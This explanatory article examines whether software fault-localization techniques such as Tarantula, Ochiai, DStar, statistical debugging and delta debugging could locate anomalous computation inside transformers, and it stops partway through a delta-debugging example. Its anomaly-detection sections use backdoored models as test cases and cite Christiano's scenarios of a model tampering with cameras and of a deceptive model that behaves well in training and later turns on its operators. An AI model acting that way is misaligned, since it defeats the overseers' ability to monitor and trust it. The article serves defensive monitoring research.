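# Localizing anomalous computation inside a model with techniques from software fault localization

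## What does it mean to locate an anomaly inside a model?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the task of flagging inputs on which a neural network produces its output through unusual internal computation. A flag applies to one input and doesn't show where in the network the unusual computation happened. Localization is the further step of identifying the parts responsible, usually as a ranked list. Software engineers have worked on a similar problem, called fault localization, for decades. Given passing and failing runs of a program, they rank its lines by how likely each is to contain the bug. Whether their methods work on neural networks depends first on what "the place where it went wrong" means in a network, which is less obvious than in a program.

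### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to it, so the vector at any depth is a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream, and researchers still describe transformers this way.

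A layer makes two additions. The first comes from its attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. The second comes from its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, puts every resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. Each of the numbers in the middle belongs to one neuron and is that neuron's activation. More loosely, an activation is any number that the network computes on a particular input, whereas the weights stay the same from input to input once training ends. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the sum, here for the state h after layer n:

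hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

Here h₀ is the vector for the original token, and the other terms are what each block added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

Information that a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so an odd event at layer 5 may still show at layer 40. Meaning in the stream lies in directions rather than individual numbers, since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Neurons do have a fixed identity, but many respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also work with learned features, which a separate training procedure extracts from the activations. "Component" here means any part that a researcher can measure or alter separately, whether a layer, a head, an MLP block, a neuron or a feature.

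### The detection task

Paul Christiano set out the task in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded. In his example, a model predicts what cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show over the next hour. Usually the predicted picture contains a diamond because the model predicts that the diamond will stay put. On some inputs, it may contain a diamond because the model predicts that a thief will tamper with the cameras. The output is the same in both cases, and only the computation behind it differs. Christiano proposes collecting cases without tampering, finding the normal reason the diamond appears in them, and checking whether the same reason explains its appearance in each new case. This is a search for outliers in how the model processes an input, which may occur even when the input looks ordinary and may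 be absent when it looks bizarre.

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in a list of experiments they hoped to see, divided the task into three parts: a function, normally a neural network; a trusted set of inputs, on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal; and a set of untrusted, unlabelled inputs, each of which the detector must classify as normal or anomalous. With labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give a stricter version in which the defender receives the trained weights and a trusted set but knows nothing about the training data. Like many others, they test mainly on backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoor has a known anomalous mechanism, which natural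 cases lack.

There is no agreed formal definition of "anomalous mechanism", and Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels call finding one "arguably the biggest part of the problem". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, David Matolcsi, formerly of ARC, illustrates the difficulty with an AI guarding a diamond. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal it, and the AI protects it by building its own swarm and shooting them down. The computation is new, because nothing like this occurred in the trusted set, but it does exactly what the owner wanted. Matolcsi doubts that any boundary will separate this defence from camera tampering. ARC had already conceded a milder form of the worry, that a detector calibrated on days without robberies may flag a clever defence. A flag may therefore indicate only that the computation is new, and a ranked list of suspect components for such an input would not locate a fault,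 because there would be none.

A detector gives each input a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which inputs are flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that score above the threshold. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million normal requests a day raises 10,000 false alarms a day. The AUROC summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous input scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a given false-positive rate. Suppose one detector scores 92% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 8% no better than chance, while a second scores 4% of normal inputs above every anomaly and the other 96% below. Both have an AUROC of 0.96, but if the operator can tolerate only 1% false positives, the first catches at least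 92% of anomalies and the second catches none. Both measures evaluate only how a detector handles inputs, so a detector can do perfectly on both and give no information about the model's components.

### Defect, infection and failure

For the question of place, the vocabulary of debugging is more exact than that of anomaly detection. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, splits what programmers loosely call a bug into a defect, which is an error in the code, an infection, which is the wrong internal state that results when the defect runs, and a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that an observer can see. (The IEEE's standard terms, according to the survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), are fault, error and failure.) Here is a program that should print the largest number in a list:

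```
1  largest = 0
2  for n in numbers: largest = max(largest, n)
3  print(largest)
```

The defect is in line 1, which sets `largest` to zero instead of the first number in the list. Given −3, −8 and −5, the program prints 0, which is a failure. Given 3, 8 and 5, it correctly prints 8. The state is still infected at first, because `largest` holds 0 where it should hold 3, but line 2 overwrites the wrong value before it affects the output. If the list begins with 0, the defect runs without causing an infection. Zeller stresses that a defect need not cause an infection and that an infection need not cause a failure.

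The lecture slides for Zeller's *Isolating and Locating Cause-Effect Chains* contain a slightly larger example. A sorting program passes its sort routine a length that is one too large, so the routine sorts a stray value from memory along with the input. With the input 9, 8, 7, the stray value is 1961. It sorts to the end, where the printing loop never reaches it, so the output is correct. With 11 and 14, the stray value is 0, and the program prints "0 11". The defect infected both runs, but only the second failed.

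A difference between a failing run and the passing ones is an anomaly, and a good place to start looking. Zeller counts it as a cause only after someone alters it and the failure goes away. A cause is not necessarily an error, because calling something an error requires a specification of what is correct. Without one, Zeller writes, "there are no errors, only surprises". This is a fair description of MAD, which has a trusted set instead of a specification.

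### Where it shows, where it acts, where it is stored

In a neural network, the weights correspond to the code and the activations to the program's state. A backdoor is therefore a defect in the weights. The trigger causes an infection in the activations, and the infection causes the attacker's chosen output. One important difference is that software methods start from runs that somebody has marked as failures. In the diamond example, the output looks right whether or not the thief has tampered with the cameras, so the monitor has to detect an infection without any visible failure.

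Locating an anomaly can mean answering any of three questions. The first is where the anomaly is visible, meaning which components have activations unlike those on the trusted set. The second is where it has a causal effect, meaning for which components restoring their activations to normal would change the output. The third is which weights store it.

The answers can differ. Suppose a 40-layer model has a backdoor that makes it approve any invoice containing a certain odd word. Neurons in layer 3 respond to the word. A head in layer 6 copies that signal to the last position in the text, where the model forms its answer. An MLP block in layer 20 turns the signal into a push towards "approve", which later layers amplify. A monitor that compares the residual stream at the last position with its values on trusted inputs would flag it as unusual at every depth from layer 6 on, and perhaps as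 most unusual at layer 35, which contains no part of the backdoor. An experimenter who restored the normal output of the layer 20 block would see the approval disappear. But the training that installed the backdoor might have changed only the neurons in layer 3, if the layer 20 block already turned signals of this sort into approvals.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether a component stores a behaviour or only helps carry it out. The usual causal test, activation patching, copies a component's activation from one run into another to see whether the component causes a difference in output. They object that a component can pass this test merely by collecting or amplifying a signal that originated upstream. Their own test uses two models with the same architecture, a base model and a further-trained version that has the behaviour of interest. It copies one component's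 weights from the trained version into the base model, keeps the input fixed, and measures how much of the internal difference between the two models the copied weights reproduce, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. For instruction following, the tests pointed to early components as the likely store, with attention heads in the middle layers gathering the signal and later components turning it into text. Because the test requires both models, a defender who has only the suspect weights, as in the strict version of the MAD task, cannot run it.

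Tools that break activations into learned features do not close the gap either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (the 2025 review) argues that they identify which features are active, while the mechanisms a MAD detector should distinguish are in the weights.

### Why detection can succeed while localization fails

Detecting an anomaly can be easier than locating it, partly because a detector can combine weak evidence from many components, while a ranking uses each component's score separately. Suppose a model has 2,000 components, and a backdoor raises the scores of half of them by 0.15 standard deviations each. If the scores vary independently, a detector that adds up all 2,000 separates triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.99. But if we rank the components by score on a single triggered input, the probability that an affected component outranks an unaffected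 one is about 0.54, barely better than chance. Real components do not vary independently, so adding up their scores will help less, but the detector will still have an advantage.

The anomaly may also involve no unusual component. Christiano considered how to catch a deceptive model, which behaves well in training for strategic reasons and then turns on its operators. He hoped that the good and bad behaviour would run through the same parts of the network by different mechanisms. If so, a detector sensitive to mechanisms could flag the change, but a list of active parts would look much the same as usual. Other detectors compute nothing per component. Lyons Keenan and colleagues make small random changes to the weights and check whether the loss on the test input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted inputs. This yields one number per input, and they leave closer examination to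 interpretability methods.

Direct evidence that a detector can be good at detecting anomalies but bad at locating them comes from outside neural networks. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) provoked disk, server and software failures in a storage cluster, recorded 171 measurements a minute, and tested 18 anomaly detectors on the resulting 215 time series. They then used the internal scores of three of the best detectors, each of a different design, to rank the measurements by how much each had contributed to the anomaly. The rankings were almost indistinguishable from random ones. Results were worst for disk failures, which affected between 4 and 12 measurements on average. Some of this may reflect the difference between measurements that show an anomaly and those that cause it, because the labels covered only the parts that the researchers had broken,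 and a detector that pointed to a knock-on effect elsewhere would have been scored as wrong. Server telemetry is very different from a transformer, but the result is enough to show that a good AUROC should not be treated as evidence of good localization.

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels are more hopeful. They suggest that many MAD methods can already pinpoint what made the activations on an input anomalous, such as an unusually large value along one direction. They offer this as a project idea and report no experiment, but the reasoning is sound for any detector that measures how far activations lie from their trusted average, since that distance can be split into contributions from separate directions. The result is a direction in the residual stream, which doesn't belong to any single component. The additive formula makes it possible to divide the anomaly among components. Projecting what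 each head and MLP block adds to the stream onto the anomalous direction gives that component's share, and the shares sum to the total. A block with a large share wrote the anomaly into the stream, but it may have done so only because it received an abnormal input from an earlier block.

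## How do test results point to a faulty line of code?

Spectrum-based fault localization ranks the elements of a program, usually its statements, by how closely their activity tracks test failures. The programmer runs the tests, marks each one as passed or failed, and records which statements ran in each. This record is called the spectrum, and an entry showing that a statement ran in a particular test is called a hit. A statement that ran mostly in failing tests gets a high suspiciousness score. The method requires no knowledge of what a statement is supposed to do. A monitor inside a neural network might supply similar data, with flagged inputs in place of failing tests and components in place of statements. Whether this would help depends on how the scores are calculated and how often the method finds the defect in an ordinary program.

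### From test runs to a ranking

Suppose a shop's checkout program adds up an order, applies a discount code and charges for express delivery:

```
B  total = sum(prices)
   if code == "SAVE10":
A      total = total - 10      (should be total * 0.9)
   if express:
C      total = total + 15
```

The code should take 10% off the order, but line A takes off 10 dollars. The shop has six tests:

| Test | Order | A | B | C | Result |
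|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | | hit | | pass |
| 2 | $40 | | hit | | pass |
| 3 | $60 | | hit | | pass |
| 4 | $100 with code | hit | hit | | pass |
| 5 | $50 with code | hit | hit | | fail ($40, should be $45) |
| 6 | $200 with code, express | hit | hit | hit | fail ($205, should be $195) |

For each line, every test falls into one of four cases, because the line either ran or didn't and the test either passed or failed. Let f be the number of failing tests in which the line ran and p the number of passing tests in which it ran. If F tests failed in total and P passed, then F − f failing tests and P − p passing tests skipped the line. A formula turns these counts into a score. Three of the best known are:

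- Tarantula: (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)
- Ochiai: f / √(F × (f + p))
- DStar: f² / (p + (F − f))

Tarantula began as a colour scheme for program statements. *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization* (Jones, Harrold and Stasko, 2002) coloured a statement red if it ran mainly in failing tests, green if it ran mainly in passing tests, and yellow if it ran in a mixture of both. The Tarantula score expresses the same quantity as a number from 0 to 1.

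Ochiai comes from biology, where researchers had used it for tasks such as clustering maize by genetic markers. In *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007) treat each line's column of hits and the column of test results as strings of ones and zeros, and look for the line whose column most resembles the results. Any measure of similarity between two such strings can rank the lines, and Ochiai gave better rankings than the eight others they tried.

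*The DStar Method for Effective Software Fault Localization* (Wong, Debroy and colleagues, 2014) introduces DStar, which raises the numerator of an older similarity measure, the Kulczynski coefficient, to a power. The "star" is the exponent, which is usually 2 but can be chosen by the user.

For line A, Tarantula gives (2/2) / (2/2 + 1/4) = 1/1.25 = 0.80. The full results are:

| Line | f | p | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
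|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1 |

The programmer then reads the code in order of score. Ochiai and DStar rank the defect first, but Tarantula ranks the express delivery charge first, even though that code is correct.

### Why the formulas disagree

Dividing the top and bottom of Tarantula's formula by f/F gives 1 / (1 + (F/P) × (p/f)). F and P are the same for every line, so the ranking depends only on p/f, the number of passing tests that ran the line divided by the number of failing tests that ran it. Line C ran in no passing test, so its ratio is 0 and its score is 1, the highest possible. It would also score 1 if it had run in only one failing test out of a hundred. The formula takes no account of the failing tests that skipped a line, which Abreu and colleagues identify as a likely reason for Tarantula's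 weaker results.

The other two formulas lower a line's score when failing tests skip it. The square of the Ochiai score is (f/F) × (f/(f + p)), the share of failures in which the line ran times the share of the line's runs that failed. C gets ½ × 1 and A gets 1 × ⅔, so A ranks higher. In DStar, a failing test that skipped the line adds one to the denominator, as does a passing test that ran it. A larger exponent favours lines that ran in more of the failing tests. C outranks B with an exponent of 1, ties with it at 2, and falls behind it at 3.

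Penalizing C is right if the program has only one defect, because that defect must have run in every failing test and test 5 failed without running C. But if the program has two unrelated defects, neither will have run in the tests that failed because of the other, so the formula penalizes both. Spectrum-based methods work well on single defects and get worse as the number of defects grows. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) describes FLITSR, a method that addresses this problem by repeating the analysis on smaller and smaller sets of tests. Depending on the number of defects, it reduced the amount of code a programmer would inspect needlessly by 30% to 90% compared with the best ordinary formula.

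When only one test fails, all three formulas put the lines that ran in it in the same order, because each of those lines has f = 1 and all three scores then fall as p rises. Similarly, if a monitor has raised only one flag, the ranking would depend entirely on how often each component had also been active on normal inputs.

### Tests that pass although the defect ran

Test 4 runs the defective line and passes, because 10% of $100 happens to be $10. Software engineers call this coincidental correctness. It harms the ranking because the pass counts as evidence that the line is correct. Without test 4, A would score 1.00 under both Tarantula and Ochiai.

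*How detrimental is coincidental correctness to coverage-based fault detection and localization?* calls coincidental correctness weak when the defect runs without infecting the program's state, as in test 4, and strong when the state is infected but the output is still correct, as with the sorting program whose stray value was never printed.

Coincidental correctness is normal in some programs. Abreu and colleagues studied the Siemens set, a standard collection of seven small C programs, in 120 versions that each contained one defect. Among runs that executed the defective block of code, the share that failed ranged from 1.4% in one program to 20.3% in another, so about 80% or more of these runs passed. They then varied this share by leaving out some of the passing or failing runs. Even at 1%, Ochiai's ranking let a programmer skip about 80% of the blocks on average. The programs have between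 20 and 124 blocks, so the programmer would still have to inspect about 4 to 25 of them.

The result shows why scoring works better than simple subtraction, which takes the lines that ran in a failing test and removes every line that also ran in a passing one. In the checkout program, this leaves nothing from test 5 and only C from test 6. One coincidental pass is enough to eliminate the defect. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, compared published results for this kind of subtraction with Tarantula's on the Siemens programs. In 93% of trials, subtraction would have left the programmer reading at least 90% of the program, which never happened with Tarantula.

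### What the method takes for granted

The counts are informative only if there are enough tests and the tests differ in which lines they run. Failing tests matter most. Abreu and colleagues found that adding failing runs never made the diagnosis worse, but that going beyond about six brought little further benefit on average. Adding passing runs helped with some defects but hurt when the defective block often ran in passing tests, and the effect levelled off at around 20 passing runs. These small numbers mattered because the researchers wanted to diagnose software while it was running, perhaps as part of an automatic recovery, when there is no time to collect thousands of observations. Recording the spectrum slowed their programs by about 6% on average.

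The test verdicts also have to be right, and in the checkout example a single wrong one can spoil the ranking. If test 1 were wrongly counted as a failure, Ochiai would give B a score of 0.71 and A only 0.67, and DStar would also put B first. If test 5 were wrongly counted as a pass, all three formulas would put C first. Missed failures can do less harm in larger test suites. When Abreu and colleagues relabelled some failing runs as passing, the results were essentially the same as when they left those runs out. They chose not to relabel passing runs as failing, because doing so might make unrelated code look suspicious. Their result therefore covers only missed failures, while an anomaly monitor also produces false alarms.

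The method also works only for lines that some tests skip. A line that runs in every test, like B, always has f = F and p = P, so its counts can't show whether it is faulty. Programs branch, so most lines are skipped in some runs. An ordinary transformer, however, computes every attention head and every MLP block on every input. If a spectrum recorded only whether each component ran, every entry would be a hit and all the components would tie. Applying the method to networks therefore requires another definition of a hit, such as an activation or anomaly score above some threshold.

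Ties are common in programs too. Statements that always run one after another have identical columns, so every formula gives them the same score. In the checkout program, both `if` lines run in every test and have the same scores as B. *Reducing the Cost of Program Debugging with Effective Software Fault Localization* (Wong, 2017) reports results for ten small Unix programs with 172 defective versions between them. With DStar, a programmer would inspect 1,805 statements in total (about 10 per version) if the defective statement always came first among those tied with it, and 5,226 (about 30 per version) if it always came last. Replacing DStar with Ochiai changes either total by only about a hundred, so on these programs the order of tied statements mattered far more than the choice between those two formulas.

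Finally, the defect has to be code that runs, but many bugs consist of missing code. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, note that in 30% of cases the fix only adds code, so the defective program has no wrong line to find. In one of their examples, a programmer forgot to check for a particular kind of expression, and the check could have gone in any of three places. They counted a ranking as correct once it reached any place where the missing code could go. This is sensible, but it makes the location of these bugs partly a matter of convention.

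### How accurate the rankings are

Researchers measure accuracy in two main ways. The EXAM score is the defect's position in the ranking divided by the number of statements in the program, or the share of the code that a programmer working down the list would inspect, so lower is better. The top-n score is the percentage of defects ranked in the first n places, so higher is better. A defect with a low EXAM score can still be far down the list. In a program with 10,000 statements, for example, a score of 0.04 means reading 400 of them. Pearson and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of practitioners considered a fault localization tool useful only if it put the defect in the top 10.

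Tarantula did well in early tests. Jones and Harrold tried it on 122 defective versions of the Siemens programs, ranking each tied statement last among its ties. In 56% of versions, the programmer would find the defect after reading less than 10% of the executable code, and in 14% after reading less than 1%. For a larger program, with 6,218 lines of executable code, the figures were 87% and 40%. The calculation took a few thousandths of a second, although reading the test records took up to 76 seconds.

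The newer formulas appeared to improve on Tarantula. Wong compared them on 23 defective versions of Ant, a Java build tool of about 75,000 lines. If ties break in the programmer's favour, a programmer would have to examine 5,964 statements to find all the defects with Tarantula, 887 with Ochiai and 672 with DStar. Raising DStar's exponent from 2 to 5 would cut the total to 228.

Most of these comparisons used artificial defects, which researchers planted by hand or with a tool that makes small edits, such as changing a plus to a minus. Pearson and colleagues checked whether the conclusions hold for programmers' real mistakes. They took 310 real defects from open-source Java projects and generated 2,995 artificial ones by editing the same statements that the real fixes changed. They ran seven localization methods, five of them spectrum-based, on both sets and re-examined ten claims from earlier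 papers that one method was better than another. Seven of the claims held up on the artificial defects, but none did on the real ones, where four differences were reversed and six were statistically insignificant.

The formulas used in spectrum-based methods perform almost equally well. On the real defects, the mean EXAM score was 0.040 for DStar, 0.041 for Ochiai and 0.043 for Tarantula. Ochiai and Tarantula placed the defect equally well in 232 of the 310 cases, Ochiai did better in 66, and Tarantula did better in 12. This may be partly because some defects cause only one test to fail, in which case the formulas have to agree. In a wider comparison of 156 methods on 395 real defects, the choice of formula accounted for no more than 2% of the variation in scores that remained after allowing for some defects being harder to find than others.

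Results on the artificial defects were misleading about which method to choose, and for any one method, they mostly predicted performance on the corresponding real defects only weakly. They did not make the spectrum-based methods look better than they are, and DStar's mean score was worse on the artificial defects, at 0.051. Backdoors are the artificial defects of anomaly detection research, so the localization method that does best on planted triggers may not be the best one for anomalies that nobody planted.

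Pearson and colleagues found that DStar ranked at least one defective statement in the top 5 for 30% of the 395 real defects, in the top 10 for 39%, and in the top 200 for 82%. Real fixes often involve several statements, and if the programmer needs to find all of them, the figures drop to 17%, 23% and 57%.

A richer spectrum might help. A statement spectrum records only control flow, meaning which code ran. A data-flow spectrum records pairs, each made up of a place where the program sets a variable and a place where it later uses that value. Two tests can run the same lines but pass values between them differently, and only the data-flow spectrum distinguishes them. In *A Study on Different Spectra in Fault Localization* (2025), Hamparsomian and Chaim compared the two on 319 defective versions from the same collection of Java projects. They scored both with Ochiai, Tarantula, and a small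 neural network trained to predict from the spectrum whether a test would fail. They counted a method as successful if it found any one of the defective lines.

| Method | Spectrum | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | control flow | 3% | 30% | 41% |
| Ochiai | data flow | 1% | 30% | 41% |
| Tarantula | control flow | 3% | 29% | 41% |
| Tarantula | data flow | 1% | 29% | 39% |
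| Neural network | control flow | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Neural network | data flow | 1% | 10% | 14% |

Adding data flow made almost no difference to Ochiai and Tarantula, and it made the neural network worse. Earlier studies had favoured data flow, including one in which it placed up to 50% more defects in the top 15. Hamparsomian and Chaim point out that those studies used fewer defective versions and, in two cases, mostly artificial defects. The neural network result is less conclusive, because other researchers have obtained better rankings with more elaborate networks.

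The first column of the table shows that even the best methods rank a defective line first for only about 3% of defects, or roughly 10 of the 319. A programmer can still check a list of ten candidates and recognize the mistake, but an automatic system that disabled the top candidate would nearly always disable the wrong one.

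## How do other debugging methods get from correlation to cause?

Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar measure how closely a line's execution correlates with failure. A line can correlate with failure without contributing to it, for example because it runs only after something else has gone wrong. Baah analysed such scores in *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization* (2012) and concluded that they find the program elements most associated with failures, not the causes. Other methods get closer to causes. Statistical debugging only observes the program, but it compares runs more carefully. Delta debugging copies values from a failing run into a passing one, and mutation-based localization edits the code and reruns the tests.

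### Predicates from many users' runs

Statistical debugging began as a way to learn from the crashes of ordinary users. In *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling*, Liblit, Aiken and colleagues (2003) added checks that record whether predicates, such as "this function returned a negative number" or "x is less than y", are true at particular points in a program. Recording a predicate gives more information than recording whether a line ran, because the predicate can be true in one run and false in another even if both runs execute the same line.

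Performing every check every time would slow the program down, so each user's copy performs only about one in 100 or one in 1,000, chosen at random. It then reports how often it found each predicate true and whether the run crashed. Each report is very incomplete, so the method needs many. At a rate of one in 1,000, a 90% chance of catching an event that happens once in a hundred runs takes 230,258 runs. Liblit and colleagues calculated that the 60 million licensed users of Office XP, each running Microsoft Word twice a week, would supply that many runs in 19 minutes.

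One of their test cases was ccrypt, an encryption program that asks before overwriting a file and crashes if the user replies with an end-of-file signal instead of yes or no. They tracked whether each of 570 function calls returned a negative, zero or positive value, which makes 1,710 predicates, and ran the program 2,990 times on random inputs. It crashed 88 times. They discarded the predicates that were never true, which left 141, and then those that were true in any successful run, which left two. One was that the function that reads the user's reply had returned nothing. The bug is that the code that follows uses the reply without checking for this. The other was that the output file already existed, which is harmless but has to be true for the question to appear. A single report of a run in which the file existed and the user replied properly would have eliminated this predicate.

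Elimination works only if the bug always causes a crash. Otherwise, a single run where the bug occurs without a crash rules out the true cause, just as subtracting the lines covered by passing tests removes the faulty line if one test runs it and passes by coincidence.

### Failure, Context and Increase

Liblit, Naik and colleagues, in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005), replaced elimination with scores. For a predicate P, let F(P) and S(P) be the numbers of failing and successful runs in which P was true at least once. Let F(P checked) and S(P checked) be the numbers in which the program checked P at all, whether or not it was true. Then:

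- Failure(P) = F(P) / (F(P) + S(P))
- Context(P) = F(P checked) / (F(P checked) + S(P checked))
- Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P)

Failure is the probability of a crash given that P is true, and Context is the probability of a crash given only that the run got as far as checking P. Their example shows why the second is needed:

```
f = ...;
if (f == NULL) {
    x = 0;
    *f;
}
```

The last line crashes because it tries to read the memory that `f` points to, and `f` is NULL, meaning it points to nothing. Suppose 1,000 runs reach the `if`. In 40 of them `f` is NULL, and all 40 crash. Unrelated bugs crash another 60. The program also checks whether the user typed an unusually long command.

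| Predicate | Crashes when true | Crashes when checked | Failure | Context | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `f == NULL` | 40 of 40 | 100 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| `x == 0` | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| long command | 45 of 300 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

`x == 0` has the same Failure score as `f == NULL`. But only runs in which `f` is NULL reach the line where `x == 0` is checked, and they all crash whatever the value of `x`, so the Increase of `x == 0` is zero. Liblit and colleagues keep a predicate only if the 95% confidence interval for its Increase is entirely above zero. For Rhythmbox, a music player, this reduced 857,384 predicates to 537.

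Increase gives higher scores to conditions at the point where the outcome was decided, which may be far from the crash. For example, the image-processing program EXIF sometimes crashed while saving a file, and one strong predictor of the crash was a condition in the code that loads files. When the condition was true, the loader stopped early and left unset some memory that the saving code later tried to use. The crash report listed only the functions involved in saving. Using the predictors, the researchers tracked down and verified three previously unknown bugs in EXIF, each in less than 20 minutes.

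However, the correction for runs that were already failing depends on branching. A transformer runs every component on every input, so a monitor with predicates such as "this head's anomaly score is above its threshold" would check every predicate every time. Context would then equal the overall share of flagged inputs for every component, and ranking by Increase would give the same order as ranking by Failure. The correction would therefore not lower the rank of a late layer that only reacts to an earlier anomaly.

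### Separating several bugs

Increase also can't rank the remaining predicates by itself, because the highest values tend to go to predicates that cover only a few failures of a single bug. Sorting by the number of failures covered has the opposite problem. It favours predicates like the long command, which go with crashes from many bugs because unusual options exercise unusual code. Liblit and colleagues combine the two considerations in a harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. With N as the total number of failing runs:

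Importance(P) = 2 / (1/Increase(P) + log N / log F(P))

In the example, `f == NULL` scores 0.85 and the long command 0.09.

To find the next bug, the algorithm takes the predicate with the highest Importance, discards every run in which it was true, and recalculates all the scores. This imitates the effect of fixing the first bug. In the example, this step removes the 40 crashes caused by the NULL pointer and leaves 960 runs, 60 of which crashed. Predicates that predict those 60 crashes move up the ranking, and predicates that duplicate `f == NULL` lose the failures that supported them.

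Liblit and colleagues tested this by putting nine known bugs into MOSS, a plagiarism detector, and running it on about 32,000 random inputs. Seven of the bugs caused failures. The first eight predicates on the final list covered all seven, with one bug appearing twice. The top ten predicates from logistic regression, a standard statistical method the group had used earlier, were all too broad or too narrow. Across five programs, isolating a bug took between 10 and 40 failing runs in which its predictor was true. Collecting them required between 100 and 21,000 total runs, depending mainly on how rare the bug was.

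### Correcting for confounding

Confounding occurs when something causes both the activity of a program element and the failure, so the element correlates with the failure even if it doesn't cause it. Suppose that 40 runs out of 100 enter a block of code that contains a defect, 20 of those 40 fail, and no other runs fail. A correct statement inside the block executes in half of the 40 runs, independently of whether they fail. Runs that execute the statement fail 50% of the time (10 of 20), and runs that skip it fail 12.5% of the time (10 of 80). The gap exists only because most of the runs that skip the statement never enter the block. Among runs that enter the block, the failure rate is 50% whether or not the statement executes.

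Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010) build this comparison into a suspiciousness score. For each statement, they use the test results to fit a linear model:

failure = a + b × (the statement ran) + c × (the condition controlling it ran)

The score is b, the estimated effect of running the statement, adjusted for the condition. In the example, b is 0 and c is 0.5. The same reasoning underlies Increase, which compares a predicate's failures with those of other runs that reached the same point. *Reducing confounding bias in predicate-level statistical debugging metrics* (2012) extends the causal correction from statements to predicates.

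Judea Pearl's back-door criterion specifies which variables to adjust for (it is unrelated to the backdoors that attackers train into models). It uses a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A back-door path is a route from the statement to the failure that starts by following an arrow backwards to one of the statement's causes. Adjusting for a set of variables that blocks all these paths removes the confounding. Debugging has an advantage over most fields that use this method because much of the graph can be derived from the code.

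Both controlling conditions and the values of variables can be confounders, since values also carry effects from one line to another. *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) adjusts for both. Its method, UniVal, records the value each assignment produces and the values used to compute it. UniVal trains a model to predict from these whether a run will fail, then estimates how much the failure rate would change if the assigned value were different and the inputs to the assignment stayed the same.

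One of the UniVal examples is a bug in Google's Closure Compiler, where a programmer wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Only two of 6,050 tests failed. Ochiai and DStar gave the faulty comparison the same score as 23 other variables and conditions, which put it in 17th place. UniVal put it fifth, and first among the conditions. A correct loop condition inside the branch that the comparison controls came 18th. When the researchers stopped adjusting for the faulty comparison, the loop condition rose to 14th and overtook it.

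On 800 versions of Java programs with real defects, UniVal had a worse average EXAM score than another method in only seven of 119 comparisons (seven methods on each of 17 projects). An improved form of the linear model, which also adjusts for the variables a statement uses, almost always came second. The comparison covered only numeric assignments and conditions, but it is good evidence that accounting for confounding helps on real bugs.

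The correction still relies on observation, and it works only if runs differ in the right ways. If a statement runs every time its controlling condition does, there are no runs with the condition but without the statement to compare against. In a transformer, nearly every earlier component can influence a later one through the residual stream, so a single component might have hundreds of confounders, and a monitor might have raised only a handful of flags to help separate them.

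### Delta debugging

Delta debugging uses experiments to find causes. It starts from one failing run and one passing run, and looks for a minimal difference between them that decides the outcome. *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) describes an algorithm that works on any difference that can be split into pieces, such as the words of an input or the values of variables. It needs an automated test that applies some of the pieces to the passing run and returns pass, fail or unresolved. A run is unresolved if something else happens, such as a different crash.

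The algorithm keeps track of a set of pieces that passes (at first, none of them) and a set that fails (at first, all of them). It divides the gap between the two sets in half, and tries adding each half to the passing set or removing it from the failing set. What it does next depends on the verdicts:

- If adding a part causes the failure, or removing it makes the failure disappear, the search continues inside that part.
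- If adding a part still gives a pass, or removing it still gives a failure, the algorithm drops that part from the gap.
- If every verdict is unresolved, it divides the gap into twice as many parts and tries again.

It stops when it can't shrink the gap any further, even by a single piece.

Suppose a billing program crashes for one customer but not for another. A programmer pauses both runs at the same line and finds eight variables whose values differ. Variable 6, which holds the customer's currency, causes the crash. Variables 2 and 7 hold a list and its length, and the program stops with an unrelated error if they come from different customers. In each test, the algorithm reruns the working case, pauses it at that line, and replaces some of the eight values with those from the failing run.

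| Test | Variables replaced | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | unresolved |
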